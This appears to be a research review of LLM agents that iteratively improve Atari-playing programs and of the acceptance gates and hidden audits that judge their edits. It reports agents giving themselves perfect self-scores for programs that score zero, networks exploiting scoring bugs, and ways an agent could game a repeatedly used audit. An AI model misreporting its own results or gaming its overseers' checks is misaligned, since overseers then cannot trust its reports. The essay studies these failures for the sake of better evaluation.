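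The main paper doesn't make clear whether `tests.py` could start the game and record the score itself. If it could, the agents had a way to get good feedback and mostly failed to use it. If it couldn't, the experiment shows what happens when an agent has to invent its own measure of success. That finding is narrower but still important, because many practical tasks have no running score.

### Why 19 points here and 864 elsewhere

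The best average in these unprotected Breakout runs was 19.1. Kuang and colleagues reported 353 and Weng reported 864, but the experiments differed in nearly every respect.

| | Guo and colleagues | Kuang and colleagues | Weng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout score | 0 to 19.1 | 353 | 864 |
| Program reported | final one | best of 20 versions | final one |
| Model | seven models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.4 in Codex |
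| Feedback | the agent's own tests | play records, full-game score, written advice | game score, logs, video |
| Budget | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | open-ended, tens of thousands of game steps |
| Help from people | weak starting program | detailed notes and partly working code | instructions to build a full testing loop |
| Input to the program | not stated in the main paper | list of objects with velocities | console memory, later images |
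| Sticky actions in scoring | changed dynamics, such as sticky actions | off | off |

The choice of which program to report explains little, since the four peaks in the earlier table are all below 20 and reporting the best version would have added about 7 points on average. The number of rounds may matter more. The best Breakout program from Kuang and colleagues came in the last of their 20 rounds, so a ten-round run might have ended too early to find it. But most of the unprotected programs were getting worse by the end, so more rounds of the same process would not obviously have helped them.

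Sticky actions can't be the main reason. Kundu's networks played with sticky actions turned on, under the standard settings that Machado and colleagues recommended, and two of the networks scored 92.1 and 184.7.

Those two networks also show how much feedback can help. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a network in a single reply, without trying it, five attempts scored between 24.5 and 51.2, with a median of 27.1. With up to 25 trials, each of which played 32 games and returned the real scores and selected moments of play, two attempts averaged 138.4. The trials showed, for example, that the paddle moved about 11 pixels per step and so kept overshooting a target zone two pixels wide on each side. A test written in advance would probably have missed that. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model also had a programming environment and more time with the trials. But the Pong result from Kuang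 and colleagues was similar, in that their best program was also much better when the model received full-game feedback.

Even the networks that Claude wrote without any feedback scored higher than every average in the unprotected runs. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Guo and colleagues tested, and it correctly recalled which bytes of console memory hold the ball and paddle positions. Knowing those positions removes most of the difficulty. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) reports that a hand-written program given the ball and paddle coordinates averaged 553 points over 100 games.

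Kuang and colleagues supplied those coordinates and an automatic serve. Their starting program for Breakout also contained working code to move the paddle to a given target, so the model only had to choose the target. Weng's agent had to find the ball and learn the controls, but it could test each guess in the game.

Missing feedback is probably the largest single reason for the low scores, with inputs and human help close behind, but the three studies differ in too many ways to measure each factor's contribution. A direct test would run the agents of Guo and colleagues twice, showing them the practice score in only one run and keeping everything else the same. The closest condition in their experiment reveals scores from a hidden audit but also rejects bad edits, so it can't isolate the effect of seeing the scores.

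## Deciding which changes to keep: acceptance gates and hidden audits

In runs without an acceptance gate, several models overwrote their best Breakout programs with worse ones. A gate can prevent this. Guo and colleagues compared a gate that uses the agent's own tests with one that uses a hidden audit. They concluded that reliable self-improvement requires an acceptance signal that the agent can't write, observe or directly optimize. Their results are good evidence that gates help, but weaker evidence that the signal must come from outside the agent.

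### One round of SEAL

The gate with the hidden audit is called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop ("exogenous" means that the evidence comes from outside the agent). After the agent submits a new program and new tests, the system does the following:

1. It runs basic validity checks and rejects the candidate if it fails them.
2. It runs the agent's new tests and logs the self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
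3. It plays the incumbent and the candidate in the hidden audit, which gives average scores $b$ and $c$.
4. It computes the slack, $\delta = \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|)$, where $\delta_{\min}$ is a minimum number of points and $\rho$ is a fraction of the incumbent's score.
5. If $c \geq b - \delta$, the new program and tests replace the old ones. Otherwise the system keeps the old program and the old tests.
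6. It returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent.

The audit games are separate from the practice games and from the games that produce the final hidden score.

Suppose the incumbent averages 14.2 in the audit, the relative slack is 0.1 and the minimum slack is 1 point. The slack is then 1.42, so a candidate needs at least 12.78 to replace the incumbent. A candidate that scores 13 replaces it despite doing slightly worse, but one that scores 8 does not.

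SEAL restores a saved copy after a rejection, which is safer than asking a model to undo its edit. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested both methods on an agent that handles airline bookings. After a saved copy of its instructions was restored, the agent behaved as it had before the edit, apart from normal variation between runs. When a model undid the edit, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain.

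#### What the slack lets through

Without any slack, the gate would reject about half of all equally good candidates by chance. Suppose each audit average has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is roughly what thirty games would give if scores varied as much as those of Kundu's Breakout networks. With a slack of 1.42 points, the gate would be unreliable for small changes, rejecting an equally good candidate 25 percent of the time and accepting one that is 3 points worse 23 percent of the time. But it would reliably stop collapses, accepting a candidate that is half as good less than 1 percent of the time.

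Small losses can also add up, because the gate compares each candidate with the incumbent rather than the best program so far. If every candidate scored exactly the minimum needed to pass, the audit score would fall from 14.2 to 3.3 in ten rounds. Comparing candidates with the best audit score so far would stop this drift, although that score would be somewhat too high because of the selection effect.

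In Pong, an incumbent scoring −21 has a slack of 2.1, so a candidate needs to score at least −23.1 to pass. The lowest possible score is −21, so the gate accepts every valid candidate. This does no harm here because no candidate can score below the incumbent.

### The limit on gates that use only the agent's evidence

Any gate can wrongly reject a good edit or wrongly accept a bad one. Guo and colleagues give a lower limit on these errors for gates that use only evidence the agent can see, such as test results. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of this evidence when an edit does not make play worse, and $P_-$ the distribution when it does. The total variation distance between them, $\mathrm{TV}$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, such as "all tests pass". If $\alpha$ is the probability of rejecting a good edit and $\beta$ the probability of accepting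 a bad one, then

$$\alpha + \beta \geq 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

The gate accepts good edits with probability $1-\alpha$ and bad ones with probability $\beta$. Acceptance depends only on the evidence, so these two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence for good and bad edits.

If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8. A gate that rejects 30 percent of good edits must then accept at least 50 percent of bad ones, and no gate can get both rates below 40 percent. Tossing a coin gives a total of 1, so with evidence this weak, even the best gate does only slightly better than chance.

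The inequality doesn't show that the distance is small for any real agent. The distance could be close to 1 if an agent tested its edits by playing many full games and recording the scores. Guo and colleagues state that the result doesn't mean the agent's evidence is useless in general or that SEAL is the only remedy. The same math applies to a hidden audit, which helps only if its scores separate good edits from bad ones better than the agent's tests do.

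*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) found in a small experiment that how well agent loops distinguish progress from stagnation depends on the task. Simulated users that the agent could not access determined the true result of each change. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, so a gate that relied on its verdict accepted every change, but the true result did not improve in 56 percent of the rounds.

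Having a separate model read and judge the agent's work did not solve the problem. The judge rejected 38 percent of the real improvements, and 44 percent of the changes it accepted had made the result worse. On another task, where the work showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge did not mistake failures for progress. A judge can't tell how well Breakout code scores by reading it, but could measure the score by running the game.

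### Breakout with and without a gate

The next table gives mean hidden scores over three runs, with half-ranges after the ± sign. In the last column, the system used the same audit as SEAL but showed the agent the audit scores after a rejection.

| Model | No gate | Gate on own tests | SEAL | Audit scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
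| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL did better than no gate for all six models, which would happen by luck about one time in 64. The average rose from 9.1 to 21.5. Three runs are weak evidence about any single model, but the agreement across models is fairly convincing.

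The gate on the agent's own tests did not help overall. The five models that finished averaged 9.6 with it, compared with 9.8 with no gate and 21.6 with SEAL. Their final self-scores under this gate were all 0.99 or 1.00. On these numbers alone, nearly all of SEAL's improvement comes from the hidden audit.

However, the conditions had different numbers of proposals, so some of SEAL's advantage could have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison.

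### The same number of proposals

In the second comparison, four models submitted the same number of candidates in every condition. The table gives the final hidden score in Breakout, with the number of rejected candidates in brackets.

| Model | No gate | Gate on own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 (0) | 16.4 (6) | 16.2 (8) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 (0) | 17.6 (7) | 20.8 (8) |
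| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 (0) | 1.6 (0) | 2.5 (8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 (0) | 19.9 (3) | 22.0 (3) |
| Average | 7.7 (0) | 13.9 (4) | 15.4 (6.8) |

Here, gating changes on the agent's own tests added 6.2 points over no gate, and the hidden audit added another 1.5. About 80 percent of the improvement therefore came without outside evidence.

Both gates helped mainly by preserving good programs. The average peak score during a run was 14.6 with no gate, 14.4 with the agent's own tests and 15.7 with SEAL. By the end of the run, the average had fallen 6.9 points from its peak with no gate, but only 0.5 points with the agent's own tests and 0.4 with SEAL. Guo and colleagues also attribute the gain to preventing overwrites rather than to more search.

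Poor tests can still make a useful gate if most late edits are harmful, because rejecting an edit then usually helps, even for the wrong reason. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the own-test gate rejected only three of GPT-5.5's candidates. The final program was still within 0.6 points of its peak, compared with a fall of 9.5 points without a gate, so the tests in that run may have been somewhat informative. A control gate that rejected the same number of candidates at random would show how much the tests helped. For MiniMax-M2.7, the own-test gate rejected nothing, so it can't have caused the difference between 1.3 and 1.6.

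The two Breakout comparisons disagree about how much the hidden audit adds. For these four models, the averages in the three-run table are 7.5 with no gate, 10.1 with the agent's own tests and 18.3 with SEAL, so the own-test gate accounts for only about a quarter of the gain from no gate to SEAL. The disagreement is clearest for GPT-5.5. With the own-test gate, its three runs averaged 7.2 and differed by only 0.4 points, but it scored 19.9 in the equal-proposal comparison.

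The two comparisons don't establish that outside evidence is necessary on Breakout. The earlier one has more runs but unequal proposals. The later one is fairer, but it gives no ranges and seems to have only one run per cell. They do support keeping the old version and restoring it after a bad edit, and they suggest that a hidden audit also helps. The best argument for a hidden audit is that the own-test gate seems to work in some runs and not in others, and you can't tell which from the agent's near-perfect self-scores.

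Another way to avoid losing a good program is to save every version and choose among them at the end. Without a gate, the average peak score was 14.6, close to SEAL's final 15.4, although noise inflates peak scores. The final choice still requires a trustworthy score, such as the competition rankings GLM-5.3 had in Dorado.

### Three other games

Guo and colleagues also compared using SEAL with using no gate on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders. Each cell shows the mean final hidden score, first without a gate and then with SEAL.

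| Model | Ms. Pac-Man | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 204 → 1,092 | −21 → −21 | 310 → 297 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1,572 → 1,713 | −16 → −4 | 282 → 392 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 364 → 552 | −21 → −21 | 137 → 315 |
| GPT-5.5 | 779 → 801 | −21 → −6 | 272 → 640 |

SEAL did better in nine of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. Some gains are large compared with the variation between runs. In Space Invaders, GPT-5.5 scored 272 ± 49 with no gate and 640 ± 28 with SEAL. Others are negligible, such as the 22 points GPT-5.5 gained in Ms. Pac-Man, where the half-ranges are 320 and 410.

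GPT-5.5's Ms. Pac-Man score without a gate is 779 in that last comparison but 879 in the earlier table. The other three models' scores match after rounding, so one of the two figures is probably a typo. If 879 is correct, SEAL did worse in that game, and the count becomes eight wins, two ties and two losses.

SEAL's gate can protect a good program only after the agent has written one. In Pong, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 ended at −21 with or without SEAL. The results for these games also don't include the gate that uses the agent's own tests, so they can't show whether the improvements needed a hidden audit.

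### Whether to show the agent its audit scores

Showing an agent its audit scores might help it understand its mistakes, or encourage it to tune its program to the audit. In the three-run Breakout table, SEAL scored higher than the visible-score version with five models and tied it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidentiality is an important part of SEAL.

The evidence for this is moderate at best. Averaged over six models, the score fell from 21.5 to 15.4 when the agent could see audit scores, but most of that difference came from Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose three SEAL runs were 52 points apart. Without that model, the averages are 18.8 with hidden scores and 15.9 with visible ones. DeepSeek's results, including the half-range, are identical to the decimal in both conditions, which would be a surprising coincidence in independent runs. Five of the six models did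 better with visible audit scores than with no gate, so much of the gate's benefit does not depend on hiding the scores.

In a small pilot on a different task, Park and Choi found that withholding the measurements had almost no effect. Their agent averaged 110.0 when it received only the verdict and 113.0 when it also received the measurements. This suggests that an agent loses little from receiving only a verdict, but doesn't show that measurements do harm.

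The idea of limiting feedback comes from machine-learning competitions, where entrants can overfit a hidden test set by submitting many slightly different entries. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes releasing a new score only when an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again, so small random changes reveal nothing. The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under ordinary score reporting, but no faster than the logarithm under the Ladder.

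### When the audit favours the wrong program

In one DeepSeek-V4-Flash run on Breakout, SEAL accepted a candidate that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL had discarded the better program and could not recover it. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores ranged from 5.7 to 8.0, and the run ended with a hidden score of 13.8. A comparable run with no gate ended slightly lower, at 12.2.

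Chance may explain part of this case. If scores vary as much as Kundu's did, the 3.8-point fall in the hidden score is less than two standard errors of the difference, and the 1.5-point rise in the thirty-game audit is well within the noise. The 19 rejections are much more clearly correct, because those candidates scored at most slightly more than half as much as the incumbent.

A wrong ordering can also persist without noise. Moser, Frolov and colleagues construct a chain of updates in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) in which every step raises the score on a limited test and lowers the true score. A Breakout audit with a short time limit could have this fault if it rewarded programs for scoring quickly and ended before they got stuck.

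Moser and colleagues also prove that no gate that always finishes can accept all the real improvements, and only those, among all possible programs. Their proof uses a program that runs the gate on itself, then does badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The limit also applies to gates that use randomness. Atari experiments largely avoid this problem because the system can play a fixed number of finite games, but the test result then holds only for those games.

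#### Using the same audit again

A hidden audit can become less reliable with repeated use, even if it returns only accept or reject. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, raises this objection to SEAL with an example. A system secretly picks one of ten tasks as its test, and each candidate can solve only one task, a different one each time. The first candidate passes with probability 1/10. After nine rejections, the tenth is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others.

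*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of the gate's past decisions. Before the tenth decision, a gate that judges one candidate per round has produced one of 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of acceptances and rejections. The agent may propose a different program after each sequence, so the gate has to guard against a lucky result from any of those programs. The danger depends on the run, and in the DeepSeek run a long series of rejections gave the agent almost no information about the audit.

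On Atari, researchers can reduce this risk by drawing new audit seeds every round, which takes little time. Ten rounds with thirty games each for the incumbent and the candidate come to 600 games. At 2012 emulation speeds, 600 games with five minutes of play each would take about half an hour, plus the programs' own computing time. New seeds would not correct an audit whose rules or time limits favour the wrong programs.

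### Gates that demand evidence of improvement

SEAL accepts a candidate unless it looks clearly worse. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a stricter gate that accepts only candidates that look clearly better. In its experiments, small language models solved school mathematics and science questions while another model edited their instructions. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the gate ignores those that both get right or both get wrong.

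The rule works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old version is right. It accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins with no losses, or ten with one. If the edit is no better than the old version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent.

In runs where no real improvement was available, a gate that kept any edit with a higher score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100 percent did not help. PACE accepted almost no edits. SEAL's slack would let through even more useless edits than the higher-score gate, although it would still block severely harmful ones.

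Comparing results game by game can also reveal damage that an average hides. Suppose a Breakout program scores 14 in each of ten games, and an edited version scores 150 once and 0 nine times because it usually fails to serve. The average rises from 14 to 15, so SEAL would accept the edit. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that counts wins and losses separately and can give losses more weight. With equal numbers of proposed edits, the gate reduced, in 19 of 20 settings, the share of previously solved questions that edits broke, and it had the highest final score in all 20.

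Strict guarantees require a lot of evidence. Sun and colleagues' REUSE gate limits the risk of accepting even one false improvement during a run. The first candidate needs eight wins and no losses if each round tests one candidate, the total risk is 5 percent, and half of that risk is assigned to the test of wins and losses. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, a candidate needs 21 wins and no losses. Lu gives a rule for fresh games that makes no assumption about how scores vary. With thirty games and a 5 percent risk, it requires an average gain of at least 45 percent of the maximum score. In Breakout that is about 386 points, so the rule is useless for improving a program that scores 14.

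Avoiding every false improvement may also do little for the final result. In experiments on classifying forest types, REUSE cut the share of accepted changes that were false from as much as 20.7 percent to zero, but its final accuracy was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing method. The false changes there were probably small, unlike the Breakout edits that halved a program's score.

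Researchers can check any of these gates with a separate set of games that never influences a decision. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) recommends reporting a score from this kind of separate set alongside the score used for selection. In that paper, testing the starting and final versions on 64 unused questions took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 budgeted for the search.

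## What a high Atari score does not show

Fresh audit games can show that a program earns its score, but not why. A language model may have read about the game before writing the program. An agent may depend on an accidental feature of the game, or earn points in a way the designers never intended. ALE also leaves out difficulties, such as time pressure, that many other tasks have.

### What models already know about the games

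People have published decades of strategy advice for Atari games, and researchers have published tables of what the console's memory bytes hold. In Kundu's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the important Breakout bytes correctly. A model that improves a program may therefore be learning from feedback or remembering a solution, and the score could be the same either way.

Models know famous games better than obscure ones. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) quizzed frontier models on Pokémon games. The models were nearly perfect on official games like Pokémon Red, but they correctly answered fewer than 30 percent of the questions about how to progress through two fan-made games. An agent with a memory system and several levels of planning then played both fan-made games and never obtained a Pokémon, the first milestone.

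Missing knowledge may not be the main cause of that failure. In a separate test of 500 short tasks from ten official games, including Pokémon Red, the best model completed 49.3 percent. The models often failed to line up a character with an object on the screen, and knowing the plot doesn't help with that.

Recall can also distort a ranking of models. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) checked for this in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose dialogue is widely available online. Scores correlated strongly with how closely the models' output matched existing text. The correlation disappeared after the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning. The ranking then followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning.

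#### Games in disguise

One way to test for recall is to keep a game's rules but change its words. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) did this with 35 games and found only a mild drop in performance. Models did best with random strings and worst with ordinary dictionary words, whose usual meanings conflicted with the rules. If the models had depended mainly on familiar descriptions, random strings should have hurt them much more.

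*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways and had each model play 100 games of each version. The models played about as well as before, but when the disguise was mild, they often recognized the game and could again use memorized positions. Under the heavier disguises, they recognized it much less often and their performance held up fairly well, which is better evidence of reasoning. But tic-tac-toe, unlike Seaquest, is small enough to analyse completely.

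Results for code are less reassuring. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), models predicted the output of short programs. Removing meaningful names from the code lowered accuracy by double digits for nearly all models, although the programs' behavior was unchanged. When the researchers changed the expected outputs, models sometimes gave the old answer, but much less often once the names were gone. Familiar names seem to help models retrieve memorized answers. The object lists that Kuang and colleagues supplied for Pong contain familiar names, including "Ball" and "Enemy".

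Li and colleagues built a similar test into TextAtari. One condition replaces nouns such as "ghost" and "paddle" with "item" in the description of each screen. But the prompt still opens with a summary of the game and its goals, so a model can easily identify the game. A stronger test would change the game so that the remembered answer is wrong, for example by swapping left and right or storing the ball's position in a different byte. A model that relied on memory would then keep making the same mistake unless it could learn from feedback.

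#### New games

In a paper described in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius and colleagues argue that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen. They propose a much harder test than Atari, in which one system learns each of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store in about as much playing time as a person needs.

The claim of almost certain failure is too strong for agents that write programs, since Claude Opus 5.5 came first in half of the unfamiliar games in Yang and colleagues' competition. But those agents had the rules and many practice matches, so their task was easier than learning a game from the screen alone.

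On Atari, recall explains a good first program better than it explains later improvements. It poorly explains the score's rise from 387 to 864 in Weng's Breakout experiment, because Codex was fixing faults it found in replays.

### Knowing the aim but failing at control

An agent can also know what to do in a game without being able to do it. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. The prompt contained four frames and the list of actions, but not the game's name or rules. The table compares GPT-4o's scores with those of Rainbow, the improved deep Q-network, at two stages of Rainbow's training.

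| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |

GPT-4o did well in games where a simple idea was enough. In Freeway it recognized that the chicken had to go up, and in Gravitar one correct decision to fire earned 250 points. In Montezuma's Revenge it correctly said that the goal was to get the key, but it could not time the jumps and scored nothing. Sasso and colleagues call this the knowing–doing gap.

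GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but newer models have a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to judge 300 turns of AtariBench play by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge found 106 failures, of which 41 involved motion or predicting an object's path, 27 involved decisions and control, and only one involved the rules. The prompts explained each game, so these numbers don't measure recall, but they suggest that a model can understand a game's rules and still play it badly.

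### Shortcuts that work only in the original game

In Pong, the computer-controlled paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from that paddle's position without tracking the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents do this. Their behavior is an example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the right answer during training.

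The usual tools for inspecting a neural network can miss this. An importance map marks the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision. In Pong, it highlights the ball and both paddles, so an observer would probably conclude that the agent is tracking the ball.

Changing the game is a more reliable check. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced altered versions of ALE games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used an expanded set of more than 224 variations on over 33 games. The variations work by overwriting console memory while the game runs. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. That should make the game easier, but the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is when the agent needs to know.

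The table gives scores in the original game and then in the altered one, without further training. IMPALA is a reinforcement learning method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once, and here it also used a more complex network.

| Game and change | Deep Q-network | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
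| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The deep Q-network and PPO went from winning Pong easily to losing badly. In Freeway, the deep Q-network could no longer get the chicken across a road where nothing moved. All of these tests used sticky actions, so sticky actions do not expose this kind of shortcut.

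The drops don't all have the same cause. An unfamiliar image can disrupt even a network that has learned to track the right object, which may explain part of the drop when the paddle and ball turn red. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a baby kangaroo but can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that trained agents put fighting before the rescue, so removing the monkeys takes away the points they had learned to collect. Their score of zero shows that they had not learned the rescue, but it doesn't show that they misread the screen.

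#### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people to check that the altered games were easier. They tested 15 games, each with one variation. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man.

The human results are good evidence that most of the changes didn't make the games harder, but the comparison with the networks is uneven. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the networks' weights stayed fixed. People also played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and as beginners they had plenty of room to improve. A network that already scores 19 in Pong can gain at most two points. But these differences don't explain a fall from 19 to −15.

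#### Whether programs have the same problem

Agents that use lists of objects should be less vulnerable to some shortcuts. Blüml and colleagues tested SCoBots, whose decision trees work from such lists, and the SCoBots' scores fell by less than 30 percent in nine of the 15 games. Colour changes had little effect on agents of this type, but most rule changes still caused large drops in score.

Readable code also lets a person look for the shortcut directly. The Pong program that Kuang and colleagues published predicts where the ball will arrive from its position and velocity, so a lazy enemy should not affect that calculation. But code can also depend on incidental details of the original game. Weng's image-based Breakout program finds objects by colour, so a red ball could make it fail just as a neural network does. Reading the code makes this weakness easier to predict.

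### Points that the designers did not intend

An agent can also earn a genuine score in the unaltered game without doing what the designers intended. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found several examples when training networks with evolution strategies. In each round, their method makes 798 copies of a network with small random changes, lets each copy play one game, ranks the copies by total game score alone, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the best 50.

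In Q\*bert, the player finishes a level by hopping on every platform of a pyramid. One network finished the first level and then began jumping around, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose quickly, reaching almost a million by the time limit, but the game did not move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game did this and describe it as a bug.

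The network triggered the bug in only eight of its 30 test games. It averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The 263,242 average describes this network poorly because its games ended either near a million or with a low score. A test of three games would have missed the bug about 39 percent of the time, since (22/30)³ ≈ 0.39.

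Another Q\*bert network exploited the game's rules without relying on a bug. It waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned enough points for an extra life, so the network could keep repeating the trick and no longer tried to finish the level.

#### Why an outside score is still only a stand-in

An agent cannot change what counts as a point when the score comes from outside it. But the designers of Q*bert chose its scoring rules for human players, who would normally earn points by clearing pyramids, and did not have to consider every sequence of joystick movements. A search through many thousands of networks will sometimes find a sequence that earns points without the intended play, and selection by score then favours the networks that produce it.

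A hidden audit would not catch this, because the same bug raises the score in the audit games. Suppose SEAL, the acceptance gate of Guo and colleagues, has an incumbent that averages 16,673 in Q\*bert, and the candidate is the network that found the bug. If the candidate averages 263,242 in the audit, SEAL accepts it. With a slack of 10 percent, later candidates then need about 237,000 points, so the gate would reject a return to ordinary play.

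It is reasonable to call the network better at Q\*bert if the question is how many points an agent can get, since the aim of an arcade game is a high score and people use bugs too. It is not reasonable if the score is meant to measure route planning or the ability to clear levels. Researchers can report the number of levels finished alongside the score to tell these abilities apart. The problem is smaller in some games. In Breakout, both walls are worth 864 points in total, so a program with that score has done what the designers intended.

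### Time that stops while the agent thinks

ALE pauses the game until the agent chooses its next action. Fu and colleagues use this pause in AtariBench to test whether a slow model understands motion. In their example from the shooting game Assault, an enemy shot hits the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. If the game kept running, a model that needed five seconds per decision would be hit every time.

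*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), from Keen Technologies, describes a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick with three motors while a camera films the game on a small screen. The game runs in ALE on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, rather than on an original console. But the game runs at 60 frames per second and does not pause while the agent chooses an action. The agent also receives its reward through the camera, as a pattern displayed beside the game.

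Displaying a frame, capturing it and moving the joystick takes about 165 milliseconds in total, similar to a human reaction time. This delay lasts roughly ten frames, while sticky actions add an average delay of a third of a frame. In the Assault example, the 165-millisecond delay would leave only about 35 milliseconds for the decision.

Agents could still learn under these conditions. Javed and colleagues trained a network from scratch on six games for five and a half hours each, with at least four repeats per game, and it improved on all six. When they moved trained networks to a second robot of the same design, performance fell in every game. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept missing narrowly, apparently because the second joystick responded with slightly different timing. The researchers continued training on the new robot in two of the games, Pong and Kangaroo, and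 the scores recovered at least partly.

These results suggest that precise constants in a program may not work in a physical setup. Weng's Breakout program corrects for a delay of one step and would need a different correction there. But a short program can choose an action in far less time than a large model, so the pause matters much less for programs. Qiu and colleagues' programs have already played browser games that did not pause.

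An agent in the emulator can also restart at once after a bad game, and 600 five-minute audit games take about half an hour instead of the 50 hours they would take at normal speed. Nothing the agent does in Breakout can break equipment, cost money or affect another person. An agent that improves by trying hundreds of bad versions of itself may therefore be useless for a job in which each bad version does damage, even if its final Atari score is excellent.

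### Claims about skill and claims about self-evaluation

All of these limits weaken the claim that a high score shows general skill. They affect the evidence about self-evaluation differently, because that evidence compares two measurements of the same program.

Prior knowledge should make self-evaluation easier. A model that knows the rules of Seaquest should be able to write a test that checks whether the submarine scores any points. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score in Seaquest with a program that scored 0 in the hidden evaluation. If the model knew the game, this is stronger evidence of poor self-evaluation than the same result in an unfamiliar game, because not knowing the rules wouldn't explain the error.

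This argument has two weak points. First, Guo and colleagues measured how well the programs played but not the models' knowledge of each game. A quiz like the one in GameBoyWorlds, given before the first round, would measure that knowledge. Second, familiarity could make self-evaluation worse if a model relies on a false memory of the controls instead of checking them, as it would in a new game.

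Shortcuts matter less for self-evaluation if the agent's task was to do well in the original game. If a Pong program wins in the hidden evaluation by following the opponent's paddle, a high self-score is correct for that game. The program's failure against a lazy enemy shows that its skill is narrow, but the self-score covered only the original version. Researchers who want to study overconfidence about altered games would have to ask the agent to predict its score in them.

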